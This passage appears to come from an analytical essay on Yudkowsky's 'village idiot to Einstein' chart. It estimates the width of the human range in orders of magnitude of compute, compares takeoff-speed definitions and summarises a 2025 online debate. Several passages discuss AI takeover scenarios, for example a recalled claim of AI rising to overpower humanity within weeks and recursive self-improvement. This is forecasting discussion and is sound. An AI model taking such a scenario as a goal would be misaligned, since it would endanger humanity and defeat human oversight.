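The 21 OOMs leave out algorithmic progress, so the shares of compute are somewhat too high for widths measured in effective compute. AI Impacts found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware in chess and several other fields. If the same holds here, the whole path is 31 to 42 OOMs, and the three widths are between 4% and 13% of it.

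On these figures, the human range is a fairly small part of the path, though a fifth is not tiny. The result also depends on the starting date. If we count only from 2010, when compute growth sped up, the 2-OOM width is 18% of the orders of magnitude gained in training compute, and 1.7 years is about 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky's diagram specifically compares the human range with the gap from chimpanzee to human. In the discussion of his post *Underconstrained Abstractions*, he notes that a human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's. If training data grows in proportion to size, as in the brain-size estimates of W, a fourfold increase takes 16 times the compute, or 1.2 OOMs. Davidson's version of the same method gives 2 OOMs from IQ 45 to IQ 155. By this measure, the human range is wider than the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The calculation considers only brain size,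 however, and Yudkowsky could answer that the two species also differ in design.

Yudkowsky's own judgements of AI systems provide another check. In a written debate with Christiano in September 2021, he considered GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In 2025 he wrote that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. If both judgements are right, AI took at most about three years to get from chimpanzee to village idiot. At 1.15 OOMs a year, that is no more than 3.5 OOMs.

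The three reference widths range from two fifths of that distance to more than all of it. They start from the average human, so a width measured from the village idiot would be larger still. These are one person's impressions of very uneven systems, but they don't support a diagram in which the human range is tiny compared with the gap below it.

### A short time

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local rise in capability, nicknamed "FOOM", in which one AI improves itself over "weeks or hours", rather than years or decades, until it is far more capable than anything else. The blogger Scott Alexander later described a similar "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to building a ring around the sun within a month. A crossing of one to three years is much slower than either scenario.

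But in *What I Think, If Not Why*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that a FOOM lasting two years, rather than weeks, would "still carry the weight of the argument". He considered anything from a week to a century a narrow window because he measured time in computing steps. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and nearly 10¹⁹ in a century.

*Hard Takeoff*, from December 2008, predicts that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole," meaning that it will not improve at a pace people could follow. If an AI's improvements help it make further improvements, its growth resembles an investment whose returns are reinvested. The essay argues that such growth would either fizzle out or explode, and that only an unlikely balance would keep it at a pace between the two.

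Hanson replied the next day, in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, that finding models in which growth explodes is little evidence that it will. He compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to that of a start-up that forecasts billions in profit because half of its possible models of demand predict them.

A crossing that takes years would count against the keyhole claim, at least up to the level of top experts. In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's readers gave a likely reason why progress would happen on human timescales, which is that people do most of the work of improving AI until it is very capable. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before fits this explanation, because AI was helping considerably but did not determine the pace by itself. Neither the explanation nor the estimate shows what will happen once AI can do all the research.

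Other definitions of takeoff speed use different endpoints. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. This summary of his definition comes from AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

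| Definition | What it measures | Verdict on one to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, "weeks or hours" | One AI's rise to far above human level | Too slow |
| Yudkowsky, two-year version | The same | About right, if the rise continues past top experts |
| Bostrom | The passage from roughly human to far beyond human | Moderate, if the whole passage takes that long |
| Christiano | The growth of world output | Undecided |

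Christiano's test depends on how much weaker AI changes the economy. At 3% growth a year, output takes 23 years to double, and doubling in four years requires 19%. Growth might first speed up when AI reaches average human ability, and output might begin to double yearly as soon as AI matches the best experts. A crossing of one to three years would then be too short for a complete four-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast by this definition. It could still be slow if AI transforms the economy before it reaches average human ability, or if businesses take several years to adopt expert-level AI.

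*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that even if AI improves gradually, it may be a small part of the economy until it is almost transformative, so the change would look sudden in economic statistics.

Christiano expects the slow version because a worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually has nearly as much impact. AI Impacts found that history mostly fits this expectation. There are only two cases in which world output seems to have doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Both were before 3000 BC, and the records for the earlier one are sparse.

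Yudkowsky is confident that no four-year doubling will come first. His counterexample is that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of a human brain but have not built any part of a space programme. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, while developers will try to make even weak AI useful. Yudkowsky replies that a few genetic changes made humans capable in many new fields at once, so such a step must be possible regardless of what evolution selected for. The crossing time cannot settle this disagreement, which is mainly about the economic value of AI below the human range.

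### How spending can shorten a crossing

The village-idiot argument is about the width of the human range, but we observe only the time AI takes to cross it. That time also depends on how quickly compute and algorithms improve. The table shows how long AI takes to cross the same width of 2 OOMs at different growth rates.

| Conditions | Growth in OOMs a year | Years to cross 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
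| 1952 to 2010, compute only | 0.17 | 12 |
| Today, compute only | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| Today, compute and algorithms | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| Algorithms as today, but spending stops growing | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Compute and algorithms after a slowdown | 0.45 | 4.4 |

The crossing takes seven times as long in the first row as in the third, although the range is equally wide in both. Much of the difference comes from growth in developers' spending. If spending stayed constant, training compute would grow by only 0.17 OOMs a year, from cheaper computing. With algorithms still improving, the crossing would then take 3.0 years instead of 1.7.

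A short crossing therefore does not show that the range is narrow. If AI took two years to cross it at 1.15 OOMs a year, the width was 2.3 OOMs, or a factor of 200 in effective compute. At the growth rate of 1952 to 2010, a two-year crossing would have meant a width of only 0.34 OOMs, or a factor of about 2. Likewise, if a crossing in the 2030s takes ten years because investment has stalled, that will not show that the range is wide.

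### The room above Einstein

Some readers take the main point of Yudkowsky's diagram to be the long line to Einstein's right. The crossing time has no bearing on how far that line extends, because it covers only the stretch from average human to top expert. AI could take forty years to cross that stretch and still be able to go far beyond Einstein's level.

In some games, such as Go, there is clearly room to play better than the best people. In others, such as limit poker and checkers, that room is limited, and computers have solved checkers completely. No comparable measurement exists for general ability. AI Impacts doesn't address how much room there is above the human range, and compares that range only with the space below it.

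Even if the room for improvement is vast, AI may not improve quickly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats speed as a separate question, which turns on how much further improvement an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led to k new ones on average. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. At k = 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes, but it would have doubled every tenth of a second if some of the neutrons had not arrived late.

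For AI, a value below 1 would mean that each improvement makes the next so much harder that progress dies out, however much room for improvement remains. Yudkowsky expects a value well above 1. His evidence is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Hanson had already questioned this kind of evidence in 2008, saying that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. Evolution also produced *Homo sapiens* without anything like the reinvestment Yudkowsky describes, so it is indirect evidence at best.

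### The 2025 exchange

In 2025 an X user wrote that the main lesson of recent years was that the village-idiot chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, at least partly out of youthful idealism. But he added that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject.

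Seven percent of 75 years is just over five years, so if he was counting in years, he allowed more time than most of the estimates here. At 0.65 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, five years of growth is about 3.3 OOMs, or 15% of the OOMs of training compute gained since the 1950s. The distance is a smaller share of the years than of the compute growth because so much of that growth is recent.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, welcomed the concession. He had long seen the chart as the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong, and thought they had never publicly acknowledged it. Adam Scholl, another participant, asked what evidence Shlegeris meant. Scholl understood the essay to argue that differences among familiar minds reveal little about how intelligent a mind could be.

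Shlegeris replied that Scholl was right and that he had sloppily read the essay as a claim about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to another. He now agreed with the essay's actual point, though he wished Yudkowsky had stated it more clearly. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he didn't need to take anything back, because the mistake Yudkowsky was admitting was about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

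Yudkowsky therefore gave up part of his claim about how quickly AI would advance, but kept his claim that there is room for intelligence above Einstein's. Several participants thought the claim about speed had originally been much stronger. One who had worked at his institute remembered the claim as being that AI would go from doing almost no intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity in days, weeks or months.

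The participants also disagreed about why the crossing was slow. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, blamed the training method. A model that learns to imitate text from the internet quickly reaches the level of the people who wrote it. To go further, it needs either examples of much better thinking, which are scarce, or reinforcement learning, which he considers less efficient. On this view, the slow part of the crossing is due to a shortage of good data, and an AI of a different design might still cross the human range quickly.

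Greenblatt answered that the measurements show no such slowdown. The length of tasks AI can complete has grown smoothly, and if anything slightly faster since developers stopped relying mainly on larger pretraining runs. Ruthenis replied by distinguishing a single training run, which takes a model from random numbers to roughly human level within months, from progress beyond that level, where each step needs new research by people. Another participant suggested that the two agreed about the growth rate but used different periods to judge how sudden the growth was.

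Later evidence favours Greenblatt on whether progress slowed and gives Ruthenis some support on the cause. The speed-up that Epoch AI found since 2024 is in mathematics and programming, where models can learn from checked answers as well as human text. AlphaGo Zero also quickly surpassed the best players without imitating human games. But it learned a single game with clear rules, so it is a poor guide to skills without a reliable score.

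Another explanation was that language models make up for weak reasoning with enormous knowledge. On this view, they cross the human range slowly because adding knowledge raises performance less than adding intelligence would. Its supporters point out that a person improves far more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. A critic answered that developers have hardly tried to make game programs learn from few examples, since they can generate unlimited games. The game programs' networks are also tiny, roughly a hundredth the size of language models, which are smaller than brains.

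Some participants denied that AI had reached the village idiot's level. Models were better than experts at some things and worse than almost anyone at others, so they had no single position on the chart. The same difficulty arises in forecasting a whole profession.

### How much warning it gives

A crossing of one to three years would give much more warning than the weeks Yudkowsky describes, but hospitals can take longer to adopt a medical AI that already works. If the best training run lasts about five months, a developer could complete two in succession during a one-year crossing and seven during a three-year one, so safety researchers would have roughly two to seven generations of models to study between average and expert level.

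The usable time is shorter than the crossing, because someone first has to notice that the crossing has begun. If noticing this takes three months, a one-year crossing leaves nine months and a three-year crossing leaves two years and nine months.

In the 2008 discussion, Hanson argued that if a two-year FOOM became visible after one year, the world would have a year to stop it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a single project's work secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. A reader thought accelerating progress would look unimpressive for most of the two years.

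Acceleration does shorten the later part of the crossing most. In the example of a 2.1-year crossing in AI research skill, AI takes about 16 months to cover the first half of the distance and less than 10 to cover the second. A government that waited until AI was halfway to the best researchers would have less than half the time left.

AI masters some tasks before others, which gives people who depend on the later tasks some extra warning, up to three and a half years in the five-task example. Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the world before the most powerful systems arrive, in which case few people would miss the signs. Yudkowsky doubts that seeing the signs would be enough, and gives the example of Covid, when rich countries stopped hurrying to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly secured their own supplies.
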